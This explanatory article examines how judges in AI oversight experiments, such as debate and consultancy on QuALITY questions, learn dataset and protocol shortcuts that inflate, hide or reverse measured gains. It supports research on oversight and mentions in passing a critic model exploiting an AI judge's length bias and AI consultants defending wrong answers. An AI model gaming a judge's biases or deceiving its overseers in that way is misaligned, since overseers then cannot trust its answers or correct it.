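# Human Judges Learning Dataset and Protocol Artifacts in AI Oversight Experiments

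## Judges in AI oversight experiments and the shortcuts they can learn

Developers train many AI systems by having people compare or grade answers, then making the kind of answer people approve of more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the problem of keeping such supervision reliable when the system knows more than its supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human performance. Many proposals split a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that experts will still disagree on some of them, and leaves open how much easier the smaller questions are than the original.

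Nobody can grade how well people supervise a system that outperforms every expert, because nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers therefore study a smaller version of the problem. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had recorded answers. They concede that unambiguous multiple-choice questions make the setting controlled and rather unrealistic. Another drawback is that a judge can reach the recorded answer by a method that would be useless on a question whose answer nobody has recorded, and still get the same score.

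### Debate, consultancy and the hidden story

The judge in these experiments is the person or weaker AI model that must decide which answer is correct without being able to check it fully. The protocol is the set of rules for helping the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a protocol in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If the material is too large for the judge, the two systems reveal small parts of it, and debate then works only if those parts cannot be false.

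Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, adapted the proposal for an experiment with human speakers. They randomly assigned one speaker to defend the correct answer and the other to defend an incorrect one. To create an information asymmetry, they let the speakers, but not the judge, read the story in question. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The judge saw the correct answer and one distractor, a wrong option written to look plausible.

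In an invented example session, the judge must decide why Captain Venn, in a story about a supply ship, turns back a day before reaching the colony. Ana must argue that Venn recognises the colony's call for help as a forgery, and Ben must argue that Venn fears a mutiny. Ana quotes a line saying that the call bore the signature of Holt, who had died in the spring, and another in which Venn rereads the call and then orders the turn. Ben quotes a line about sullen faces at dinner and adds that the crew had refused an order. Ana answers with a third quote, in which the crew obey that order without a word. The judge chooses the forgery with 85% confidence, and the screen shows that this is correct.

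Consultancy removes one of the speakers. The judge might meet only Ben, who would talk about sullen faces and never mention Holt unless the judge happened to ask the right question. In the standard design, the consultant's assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues double the consultant's allowance of text and quotes to keep the amount of argument per round the same as in debate. They intend consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. However, a model in ordinary use may be right far more than half the time.

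To put the judge at a disadvantage, experimenters can hide a text from the judge or use speakers that are stronger models than the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), who draw this distinction in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, prefer to hide a text because a judge who has the same information as the speakers can answer from personal knowledge and ignore the transcript. The hidden text can also be nonfiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judge claims about COVID-19 without seeing the underlying scientific articles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hide no text and have lay judges assess a strong model's arguments about unfamiliar technologies.

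### Artifacts and general skill

A cue is any observable feature that a judge can use to predict the correct answer. Its validity is the share of cases in which following it gives the correct answer, so with two balanced options a worthless cue has a validity of 50%. The judge in the invented session had at least five cues, and all of them pointed to the forgery. Ana's quotes supported her claim. She had three quotes to Ben's one. Ben had said something false and Ana had exposed it. The judge also recognised Ben's long, apologetic sentences from an earlier session in which Ben had defended a wrong answer. This question writer also liked to build wrong answers out of characters' feelings. Seeing the choice confirmed on screen reinforced all five cues at once, so the judge could not tell from that feedback which ones were valid.

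A cue is a dataset artifact if it depends on how people wrote or selected the questions and answers, and a protocol artifact if it depends on the experiment's rules, interface or particular speakers. General oversight skill is the ability to find the correct answer even when the questions, writers, speakers and format change. The working test is whether a cue would still predict the truth if someone replaced the question writer, Ben or the quoting software. Suppose that, when an answer about plot competes with one about feelings, the plot answer is correct in 70% of one writer's questions but 50% of another's. The cue helps judges only on the first writer's questions, so it is a dataset artifact.

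A cue can keep working after one change and stop working after another, so generality is a matter of degree. Using an artifact may be the most sensible thing a judge can do within the experiment, so it isn't a sign of laziness or bad faith.

Checking whether a quote supports a claim comes closest to a general skill. Holt's death is relevant to whether Holt could have signed the call, no matter who wrote the question or found the line. But judges also rely on the format when they check quotes. The software that Khan and colleagues built marks a quote as verified if its words match the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so a verified quote can still come from the wrong scene or stop one sentence before the narrator takes it back. A judge who has come to read the mark as a sign of truth has learned a habit specific to this format, and it will fail against a speaker who quotes accurately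 but misleadingly. The general skill still requires real evidence, and Khan and colleagues warn that without any verification, the speaker with the wrong answer could simply invent a story in which it is right.

Judges can count quotes instead of reading them, which takes less effort. The count predicts the correct answer if the story contains more material supporting that answer and both speakers quote all they can find. But a skilled speaker can fill any quote allowance with irrelevant lines, and a correct answer may rest on one decisive sentence. Noticing when a speaker pressed for evidence on the central point produces none is a related habit that applies more widely. It is informative wherever a true claim would have left evidence that the speaker could have found.

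Penalising an exposed lie is harder to classify. The original debate proposal had judges vote automatically against a speaker caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule, but their judges still came to decide strongly against speakers they caught in an obvious lie. This makes some sense in general, because a false answer usually needs false statements to support it. But honest speakers in the same experiment sometimes misread the story, at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help, and a dishonest speaker could persuade the judge that the honest one had lied. Asking whether the answer is still supported without the falsehood carries over to new settings. Ben's refused order was the main support for the mutiny, so the answer failed without it. If Ana had got the ship's name wrong, a judge following the rule that the first speaker caught loses would have rejected the correct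 answer. That rule's validity depends on how careful the honest speakers are, and Michael and colleagues expect it to become more useful as speakers improve.

A judge can't identify the right answer just by recognising Ben's style, because Ben's side is assigned at random. The judge must also know how Ben writes when defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues note that the dishonest speaker often takes longer to write, so their platform showed the judge the two speeches only once both speakers had submitted them. It also hid the participants' identities until they had filled in a feedback form. AI speakers can give themselves away more crudely, by conceding. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model conceded whenever it had the wrong side, judges would score 100%, but the protocol would still be useless on questions where neither the experimenters nor the model knew the answer.

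The instructions partly invite judges to use knowledge of which wrong answers a writer favours, even though this looks like a plain dataset artifact. Michael and colleagues ask judges to pick the answer that the question writer marked as correct, and they explain to everyone how the questions were written. They acknowledge that the debates therefore become judgments about what the writer had in mind, including the writer's mistakes. Working out what a person means by a question is a general skill, and it will be needed when people ask a deployed system ambiguous questions. Expecting this writer's wrong answers to be about feelings helps only with this writer's questions. Both involve thinking about the writer, so an observer who sees only the judge's choices could not tell which one the judge used.

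### Biases that judges bring along

Judges also have biases that they did not learn from experiments. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) discuss confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to neglect evidence against it. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and translation into a constructed language. They saw the answer of a model that was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, they were more confident in the model's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong.

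A bias of this sort need not favor the correct answer. Carro and colleagues designed their experiment so that about half of the judges start with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The beliefs influence the judges' first answers, but across the whole group they don't indicate which answers are correct. A judge adopts a learned shortcut, by contrast, because it has been rewarded, and has a reason to drop it when the rewards stop. Khan and colleagues found a bias of the first kind in people, who tended to prefer whichever option came first, most noticeably when they saw no arguments. The order of the answers was random, so this preference gave them no advantage.

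Speakers can learn to exploit a judge's bias even if the judge learns nothing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with AI-generated feedback, reports that in preliminary runs a critic model exploited an AI judge's bias toward long text until the experimenters limited the text's length.

In human judges, a learned shortcut can be hard to distinguish from an existing bias. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered exam questions with a model's help. Participants who ended up correct took fewer turns on average (4.5 versus 5.6). The reanalysis suggests that many answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that stops being oversight once the model knows far more than the person. Participants might have learned to defer because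 it was rewarded, or they might have trusted the model from the start, and we can't tell which from the turn counts. A bias should be visible in the first session, whereas a learned shortcut should grow with rewarded practice.

Either way, the resulting error is systematic. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes such error from random noise, which repeated questioning can average out. Adding judges would therefore help little if they had all learned the same shortcut from the same sessions.

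### Feedback, repetition and shared tips

A judge can learn that a cue pays only if something reveals the right answer. Michael and colleagues showed it to all participants after every session, so that judges could correct their mistakes and become as effective as possible with limited data. They add that a deployed system will not necessarily offer such feedback. Their scoring rule also made quick cues attractive. A judge's score was

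log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15 before the penalty, and every extra round costs another 0.05. A cue that brings the judge to the same confidence one round earlier is worth 0.05, whether or not it would work anywhere else. Pay did not depend on the score, but a leaderboard did.

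Judges who complete many sessions can generalise from them. In that experiment, 19 people served as both speakers and judges and completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, or about 22 judgments each if they had shared the work evenly. Each person judged only one question per story, so they could not use knowledge of a plot from an earlier session. But they could still become familiar with the question writers' habits, the other speakers and the interface, and use that knowledge in later sessions.

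Judges can learn cues from each other's tips as well as discovering them on their own. Michael and colleagues list suggestions from the group's regular feedback sessions. One was to confront a consultant with a story that favours the opposite answer, which might well help against any speaker. Others were specific to AI speakers. Judges were advised to be wary of arguments with very few quotes, because the models were "bad at spin", and to ask for a summary of the whole story, because a model's training might lead it to give away the correct answer. The reasons given for these tips are specific to one generation of models. The list is direct evidence that participants shared such cues, but not of how often a tip decided a case.

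Bowman and colleagues also revealed the answer after each question, which they call a departure from the sandwiching design. They did not expect participants to learn reusable lessons about the subject matter, because the questions were so varied. Five of their eight participants did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, and the average gain was 0.7%. With only 50 questions per person in each half, this is evidence against a large learning effect but doesn't rule out a modest one. The participants' notes show that they did learn about the model, coming to trust its facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Those lessons would mislead them when judging a model with different weaknesses.

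Other experiments limit judges' opportunities to learn shortcuts. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after initial training, expressly to reduce learning effects, although anything the judges learned in training could persist. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single debate, so no shortcut could carry over from one debate to the next. Neither design suits an oversight system that relies on experienced people. Michael and colleagues' plan for training AI debaters calls for skilled human judges who receive continuous feedback, and judges can learn shortcuts under those conditions.

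## How a learned shortcut changes measured accuracy and protocol gains

Most experiments summarise a judge's work in one figure, the share of questions the judge got right. That figure mixes questions the judge really evaluated with questions the judge settled by a shortcut. A simple model separates the two. Suppose that a judge settles a share *k* of the questions by real evaluation, for instance by checking whether the quotes support the claims, and is right on a share *g* of them. On all the other questions the judge follows a single cue of validity *v*. Then

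accuracy = *kg* + (1 − *k*)*v*.

If a judge has no useful cue and guesses on those questions, *v* is 0.5. The values in the three cases below are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Inflated, hidden and reversed gains

In the first case, judges evaluate half of the questions (*k* = 0.5) and get 90% of those right (*g* = 0.9). If they guess on the rest, their accuracy is 0.45 + 0.25, or 70%. If they instead use a cue with a validity of 0.7, their accuracy is 0.45 + 0.35, or 80%. If only debate offers this cue, perhaps because it consists of comparing how many quotes each speaker used, the protocol gain (accuracy under debate minus accuracy under consultancy) is ten points, even though debate judges evaluate the same share of questions as consultancy judges and are no more accurate on them. The gain would disappear on a set of questions where quote counts didn't predict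 the correct answer.

A cue present in both protocols can hide a real gain. In the second case the cue has a validity of 0.8 everywhere, and judges evaluate 60% of the questions in debate but only 50% in consultancy. Without the cue, judges would be right 74% of the time in debate and 70% in consultancy. With it, they are right 86% and 85% of the time, so a true gain of four points shrinks to one. Debate judges evaluate an extra tenth of the questions, but consultancy judges already get 80% of that tenth right by following the cue. In general, the gain here is the difference in *k* multiplied by (*g* − *v*). It falls to zero when the cue is as accurate as evaluation, and if the cue is more accurate, the protocol with more evaluation scores worse.

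A gain can also change sign if only consultancy offers a cue. Suppose debate judges evaluate 60% of the questions and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 74%. Consultancy judges evaluate only 50% but use a cue with a validity of 0.7 on the rest, for an accuracy of 80%. Debate then appears to do harm, although its judges evaluate more of the questions, as oversight requires.

In the third case, the 80% judge from the first case moves to new questions on which the cue has reversed, so *v* is 0.3. This could happen if speakers with wrong answers had learned to fill their speeches with quotes. Accuracy falls to 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%. A judge who had never learned the cue would score ten percentage points higher, because the practised judge gets most of the unevaluated questions wrong instead of half of them.

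| Illustration (*g* = 0.9 throughout) | *k* | *v* | Accuracy | Accuracy with guessing instead of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in debate only: debate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 80% | 70% |
| Cue in debate only: consultancy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Cue in both: debate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 86% | 74% |
| Cue in both: consultancy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% | 70% |
| Cue reversed on new questions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% | 70% |

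Accuracy figures alone cannot show which of these cases an experiment resembles. Michael and colleagues report that their judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. If *g* is 0.9, the consultancy figure fits judges who evaluate 60% of the questions and guess on the rest. The debate figure fits judges who evaluate 85% and guess on the rest, but it fits equally well if they still evaluate 60% and answer the rest using a learned cue with a validity of 0.75. Debate greatly improves oversight on the first reading but not at all on the second. The judges' mistakes offer some support for the first reading. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to supply.

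A different measure of performance can remove one kind of shortcut. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge whether a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic task was correct. The stronger models solved between 60% and 74% of the tasks when working alone, so a judge that accepted every answer would score roughly that well without reading any of them. Elasky et al. therefore preferred macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 70% on accuracy but only 41% on macro-F1. Macro-F1 does not help against a cue such as quote counts, which favours different verdicts in different cases.

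### Cues that need two speakers

A cue is available only under protocols that let the judge observe it. Some cues require comparing speakers, such as who used more quotes, wrote more, replied sooner, or left the other's last point unanswered. Others need only one speaker, such as a concession, a refusal to quote a requested passage, or a mark showing that a quote failed verification. Even a judge who reads no arguments sees the wording of the answer options, so that cue is available under every protocol and tends to hide protocol gains.

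Many features can serve as either sort of cue, but a comparison usually makes them more reliable. Suppose the number of quotes per speaker follows a normal distribution, and speakers with the correct answer average one standard deviation more. A debate judge who picks the side with more quotes is then right 76% of the time. A consultancy judge can only compare one speaker's count with the usual count, and is right 69% of the time. If stories also differ in how many quotable lines they contain, and differ as much as speakers do, the consultancy judge's accuracy drops to 64%, while the debate judge's stays at 76% because both speakers draw on the same story.

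Studies of AI judges find a similar difference between comparing two answers and scoring each separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had liked less and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges comparing the two answers switched to the altered one in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when they scored each answer alone. Forced choices may explain part of this gap. On answers of equal quality, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges comparing pairs declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A consultancy judge also has to choose between two answers, so consultancy differs somewhat from separate scoring.

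The difference also appears with recorded speech. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) added a second of silence to each end of a clip. One AI judge gave the padded clip almost the same score as the original but preferred it in only 7% of direct comparisons. Other judges reacted inconsistently to silence, but direct comparisons revealed a preference for louder clips that was often barely visible in separate scores.

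Comparison can also improve real evaluation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that AI judges rank systems more reliably by comparing them in pairs than by scoring each one, however many test questions the scoring uses. The same judges favoured whichever system came first, and this bias was 1.23 times the median difference the evaluation was meant to detect. If human judges behave similarly, a protocol gain for debate could come from both better evaluation and a more usable shortcut.

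People respond to superficial features when they judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or exploit anchoring, people's tendency to rely on the information they see first. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing an innocent suspect. Judgments moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The experimenters kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary speeches may influence people less.

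This result gives a rough sense of scale for the model. A shift of 8.6 points would appear if about 17% of the judges always sided with the rewritten speeches and the rest ignored the rewriting. The cue was designed to be right half the time, so following it brought no advantage. If it had been right 70% of the time, those judges would have scored 70% instead of 50%, raising overall accuracy by about 3.4 points. That is well below the ten points in the first illustration, but judges who had learned from feedback that the cue was useful might follow it more often.

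Cues from a single speaker can also raise accuracy. Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant's instructions and found that concessions then affected an extra 3% of the questions. If judges would otherwise have guessed on those questions, this change alone would add 1.5 points to accuracy. When they gave the speaker with the wrong answer separate advice on deception, accuracy also rose, usually because the model admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

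The AI consultancies in Michael and colleagues' experiment may show the same thing in human judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The paper suggests that a badly executed lie, or a good argument for the opposite answer, gave the consultant away. Accuracy was 80% in AI consultancy and 78% in AI debate, so debate showed no gain. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If the AI consultants had deceived judges as often, consultancy accuracy would have been about 67%, and debate would have led by about 11 points. This calculation is rough, because clumsy AI speakers probably gave themselves away in debates too. Spotting a bad lie also involves some real evaluation.

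Experimenters can remove some of these cues in advance. Khan and colleagues limited all transcripts to 900 words, allowing consultants 300 words per speech and debaters 150, so that debate could not raise accuracy merely by giving judges more to read. Debaters' speeches could still range from 70 to 150 words, so a judge could see that one was longer than the other. Khan and colleagues also assigned the consultant's answer at random each time instead of giving every judge an equal number of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had believed the first several consultants would have had a reason to doubt the rest.

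### How much feedback a judge needs

Learning a cue from feedback means telling its record apart from luck. If a cue is worthless, the share of cases in which it turns out right varies around 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√*n* after *n* cases. A common rule of thumb asks for a lead of two standard errors, which is 1/√*n*. A cue of validity *v* has an expected lead of *v* − 0.5, so the number of cases needed is

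*n* = 1/(*v* − 0.5)².

This gives 100 cases for a 60% cue, 25 for a 70% cue, and about 11 for an 80% cue. These counts include only cases in which the cue favours one side, so if the two speakers use the same number of quotes in half of the debates, the judge needs twice as many debates. Even then, a judge has only a roughly even chance of seeing a convincing record, because the observed share will fall below the expected one by chance about half of the time.

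An individual judge in the existing experiments could therefore learn a strong cue, but mostly not a weak one. Each judge had about 22 sessions with feedback in the study by Michael and colleagues, and 24 training questions in the study by Khan and colleagues. Either number is about enough to learn a 70% cue, provided the cue works in all four formats that each study split its sessions among. Each participant in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues found out the answers to 100 assisted questions, which is enough to learn a 60% cue.

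A judge who sees only one debate can't learn a cue this way. Liu and colleagues gave each participant only one practice round with feedback, so the shift they measured must come almost entirely from preferences participants already had. Carro and colleagues also gave each person a single debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not rise in consultancy. Existing preferences might have contributed to the increase.

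Judges may start using a cue long before it meets the two-standard-error rule, the point at which a careful statistician would accept that the cue works. A judge who would otherwise guess loses nothing by following a cue that has been right in three cases out of five. Following it does harm only if the judge relies on it for questions where real evaluation would have helped, or if it favors wrong answers on later questions.

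Watching many cues also produces false discoveries. A worthless cue will be right in at least 9 of 11 cases about 3% of the time, so a judge who tracks 20 unrelated worthless cues has almost a 50% chance of seeing at least one do this well. The judge may then confidently rely on a cue that does not improve accuracy.

Judges learn a shortcut faster when they share tips, partly because sharing pools their experience. Michael and colleagues collected 163 sessions with AI speakers, enough in total to detect a cue with a validity of about 58%, which no individual judge could have done. A new judge who gets a tip also knows which cue to watch, so the judge can use it in the first session and needs to check only one cue instead of 20.

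However, the group did not pool its records systematically. Its feedback sessions reviewed the debates that had gone wrong, and mistakes alone are not enough to judge how valid a cue is. If judges always follow a cue that is right 80% of the time, the cue will have failed in every case they get wrong, so it will look useless to anyone who reads only those cases. A cue that nobody used could look excellent for the same reason. Tips from these sessions may have been sound, but there was less evidence for them than the number of sessions would suggest.

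### Where the model is too simple

Real judges combine the evidence with the cue, rather than evaluating some questions and leaving others to the cue. Suppose the quotes make Ana's answer 70% likely, while a cue with a validity of 60% favours Ben. A judge who weighs the two correctly, treating them as independent, gives Ana's answer about a 61% chance. The cue has reduced the judge's confidence without changing the choice, so it has no effect on accuracy. A cue with a validity of 80% would have reversed the choice. Shortcuts therefore change verdicts most where the evidence is weak, and no fixed share *k* describes this exactly.

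Many cues also correlate with real quality. A story with plenty of evidence for the correct answer gives the honest speaker more to quote, and it also makes the question easier to evaluate. The cue may then be most accurate on questions the judge can answer without it. If it is right on 90% of the questions a judge can evaluate and on 50% of the rest, and the two groups are equally large, its overall validity is 70%, but it adds nothing to the judge's accuracy. The formula, applied to the overall figure, would predict a gain of ten points. It would instead underestimate the gain if a cue worked best on the questions that are hardest to evaluate.

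The share of questions that judges evaluate, *k*, may change with the protocol. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models and found that adding a critic improved the AI judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of them. In the other two, the critic did not raise the judge's score. The judge checked the answer much less often once it could read the critic's speech, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise.

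Practice could have a similar effect on people. Imagine a judge who evaluates half the questions (*k* = 0.5) and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. The judge then learns a cue with a validity of 0.8 and, because it works well, evaluates only 30% of the questions and uses the cue on the rest. Accuracy rises to 83%, and feedback encourages the judge to keep using the cue. On new questions where the cue is worthless, the same judge scores 62%, eight points below their starting accuracy. Practice can also make people better at evaluation, raising *k* or *g*, and in the original experiment accuracy would follow the same rising curve in either case.

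## What judges can guess from the question and answers alone

The wording of the answer options may help judges guess the correct answer, depending on how people wrote and selected the questions. Most of the human debate studies discussed here took their questions from QuALITY.

### From writers to debate questions

Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers for *QuALITY* (2021), most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions. Most readers with unlimited time had to agree with the writer's answer, most of them had to call the question answerable and unambiguous, and most readers with only 45 seconds of access to the text had to get it wrong. On average, 4.2 questions in ten earned the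 bonus, and bonuses made up almost 30% of the writers' pay. Between rounds, the writers learned how their questions had done and which wrong answers readers had found most tempting.

Five readers answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and options for as long as they liked before the text appeared. Then they had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text, answered, and named the best distractor among the options they had rejected. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions. About half of these form the HARD subset, the questions that most of the timed readers got wrong.

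The debate studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues filter the questions further, using only HARD questions about science fiction stories, and only those that every unhurried reader answered correctly. They then reduce the four options to two, the correct answer and the distractor that readers most often voted best. Those votes are noisy, with agreement among voters of only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In addition, 59% of the questions that Michael and colleagues used came from the part of the dataset with just three voters per question.

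### How a cue could get in

Writers have to invent the wrong answers, so their habits can show more in these than in the correct answer, which has to fit the story. Pang and colleagues also gave all the writers the same list of suggested themes, starting with characters' feelings and motivations, so different writers may have developed similar habits.

Habits that the writers share matter more here than the habits of any one writer. A judge with about 22 sessions would see each of the 22 writers' work roughly once, but would need 25 cases from one writer to establish even a cue that is right 70% of the time. A habit that runs through the whole dataset could show up in every session.

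The bonus gave every writer the same incentive to make hurried readers answer incorrectly. A writer could do this by using the story's own words in the wrong answers and paraphrasing the right one, so that a keyword search would lead to a wrong answer. In a simple check for this, Pang and colleagues found that choosing the option with the largest share of words from the text gives the correct answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across the full dataset, then, a judge would gain almost nothing by either choosing or avoiding the option with the most overlap.

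Filtering can create a cue that the writers did not introduce. Suppose that in 1,000 two-option questions, the more natural-sounding option is correct exactly half the time. Hurried readers, who guess by what sounds natural when unsure, solve 60% of the questions where that option is correct and 40% of the others. The HARD subset keeps the questions they miss, 200 where the natural-sounding option is correct and 300 where it is wrong. That option is therefore right only 40% of the time in the subset, and a judge who always rejects it scores 60%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that hurried readers sometimes guess from the wording.

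Trusting the natural-sounding answer could also mislead judges who practise on easier material. Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions about magazine articles, revealing the correct answers, and tested them on HARD questions about fiction, which were chosen partly because hurried readers had got them wrong. A judge who learned this habit in training would have carried it into the test.

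Keeping only the best distractor makes the right answer harder to guess. It removes the least plausible wrong answers and rules out tricks that need several options, such as finding two similar answers and picking one of them.

One of the questions that Michael and colleagues used shows how hard it is to say what a guess is based on. It asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to the Cubans. The two possible answers are that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, or that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Anyone who knows some Cold War history will find the second answer natural, but might distrust it for that reason if they also know how the writers earned their bonus. The scapegoat answer is correct. The judges in a debate and a consultancy on this question both started at 50%.

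### Tests with part of the input missing

Researchers who build language datasets look for such cues by hiding the information a model is supposed to need. If the model still beats chance, the remaining text helps predict the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied this test to a task in which a model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers had written the second sentence of each pair. A simple classifier given only that sentence was right 67% of the time on one large dataset, about twice the score for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "nobody" helped it identify contradictions, because negating the first sentence is an easy way to contradict it.

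Some writing habits are specific to individual question writers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that models did better when told which crowdworker had written an example, and often did worse on examples by people whose work was missing from the training data. Pang and colleagues guarded against this by minimizing the overlap in writers between QuALITY's training and test questions. That protects a test of models, but not a debate experiment that draws its questions from several of the dataset's splits at once, as both debate studies did.

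Pang and colleagues ran their own partial-input test, giving models the question and the four options but no text. The best model was DeBERTaV3-large, which they trained on RACE (a collection of about 88,000 reading-comprehension questions), on QuALITY, or on both in sequence.

| Training of the question-only model | Test questions, all | Test questions, HARD | Development questions, all | Development questions, HARD |
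|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE only | 36.5% | 30.0% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| QuALITY only | 39.7% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| RACE, then QuALITY | 43.3% | 38.2% | 41.4% | 39.2% |

All of these scores are above the 25% expected from chance. On the test questions, the best score is only 12.1 points below what the same model achieved with excerpts from the text, though Pang and colleagues partly attribute this small gap to the models' poor use of the text. Scores are lower on HARD questions throughout, so filtering with hurried readers removed some, but not all, of the cues the models relied on.

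The difference between the first and last rows is the closest measure here of a dataset artifact. A model trained only on RACE can use general plausibility and the habits of exam writers. Further training on QuALITY adds 8.2 points on the HARD test questions and 4.9 on the HARD development questions. Since few writers appear in both training and test questions, most of this gain probably comes from patterns that writers share. Some of it may come from learning what tends to happen in science fiction stories, which would also help with other writers' questions about similar stories.

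These figures are for four options, but debate judges see two. For a rough conversion, suppose the model can identify the right answer to some questions and guesses evenly on the rest. A score of 38.2% then means it can identify 17.6% of the answers, which would give it about 59% with two options. The real figure is probably lower, because the remaining distractor is the one people found most tempting.

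Later models can often guess the answer without seeing the question either. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), large language models saw only the answer options. Across four models and three datasets, they beat the policy of always choosing the most frequent answer letter in 11 of 12 combinations. A model can sometimes reconstruct the question from the options, which is closer to real inference than to exploiting a writer's habit. It may also have seen the test items during training, and the paper includes separate prompts to check for memorised answers. Memorisation is a particular risk with QuALITY because its science fiction stories are freely available online, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably contained them. Researchers would therefore need to check a current model's high question-only score for recall before treating it as evidence of a cue.

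### What people guess without a transcript

Khan and colleagues measured the no-transcript baseline with human judges, who saw the question and two answers but no arguments. They were right in 60% of 480 judgments on 24 questions. AI judges given the same information scored 48%.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The AI result comes from the 47 questions in the main human test, where the standard error is about seven points. The 24 questions formed a separate experiment, run three weeks after the main one began. Khan and colleagues say that each experiment used different questions, because a judge cannot see the same one twice. But their ten listed experiments add up to 247 questions, and they report only 200 usable ones, so some repetition seems likely. It is unclear whether any of the 24 were also in the main test. Because the 60% and the 88% that human judges reached with debate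 come from different sets of questions, the 60% is only a loose reference point.

With so few questions, the estimate is also imprecise. People who look at the same two answers tend to lean the same way, so judgments on the same question aren't independent. If all 480 judgments (20 per question) were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 64%. If all judges agreed on every question, there would effectively be only 24 observations, and the interval would run from about 40% to 80%. The interval includes 50% once the correlation between two judges' results on the same question exceeds roughly 0.22.

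Five giveaway questions would be enough to bring accuracy to 60%, if every judge got those five right and split evenly on the other 19. The judges did beat chance on these 24 questions, but another 24 might contain one giveaway, or none.

Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how the judges chose their answers. They may have used background knowledge to judge which answer makes a better story or fits how people usually behave, which would also help with questions from other writers. Or they may have picked up these writers' habits over the roughly 150 judgments each had made by then. Nobody had told them the correct answers since their training, but a judge who is right in 88% of debates finishes most of them knowing which answer was correct, and could notice what such answers have in common. A group of newcomers answering the same 24 questions would have helped to separate the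 two explanations, since newcomers have the background knowledge without the practice.

A baseline above 50% also changes how to read the main results. In the model from the previous section, judges are right on 90% of the questions they evaluate. If they score 50% on the rest by guessing, their overall accuracy of 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy implies that they evaluated 95% and 70% of the questions. If they score 60% on the rest, those shares become 93% and 60%. The wording cue would then have hidden part of debate's advantage, because the gap between the shares is 33 points rather than 25.

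### Judges who report no opinion

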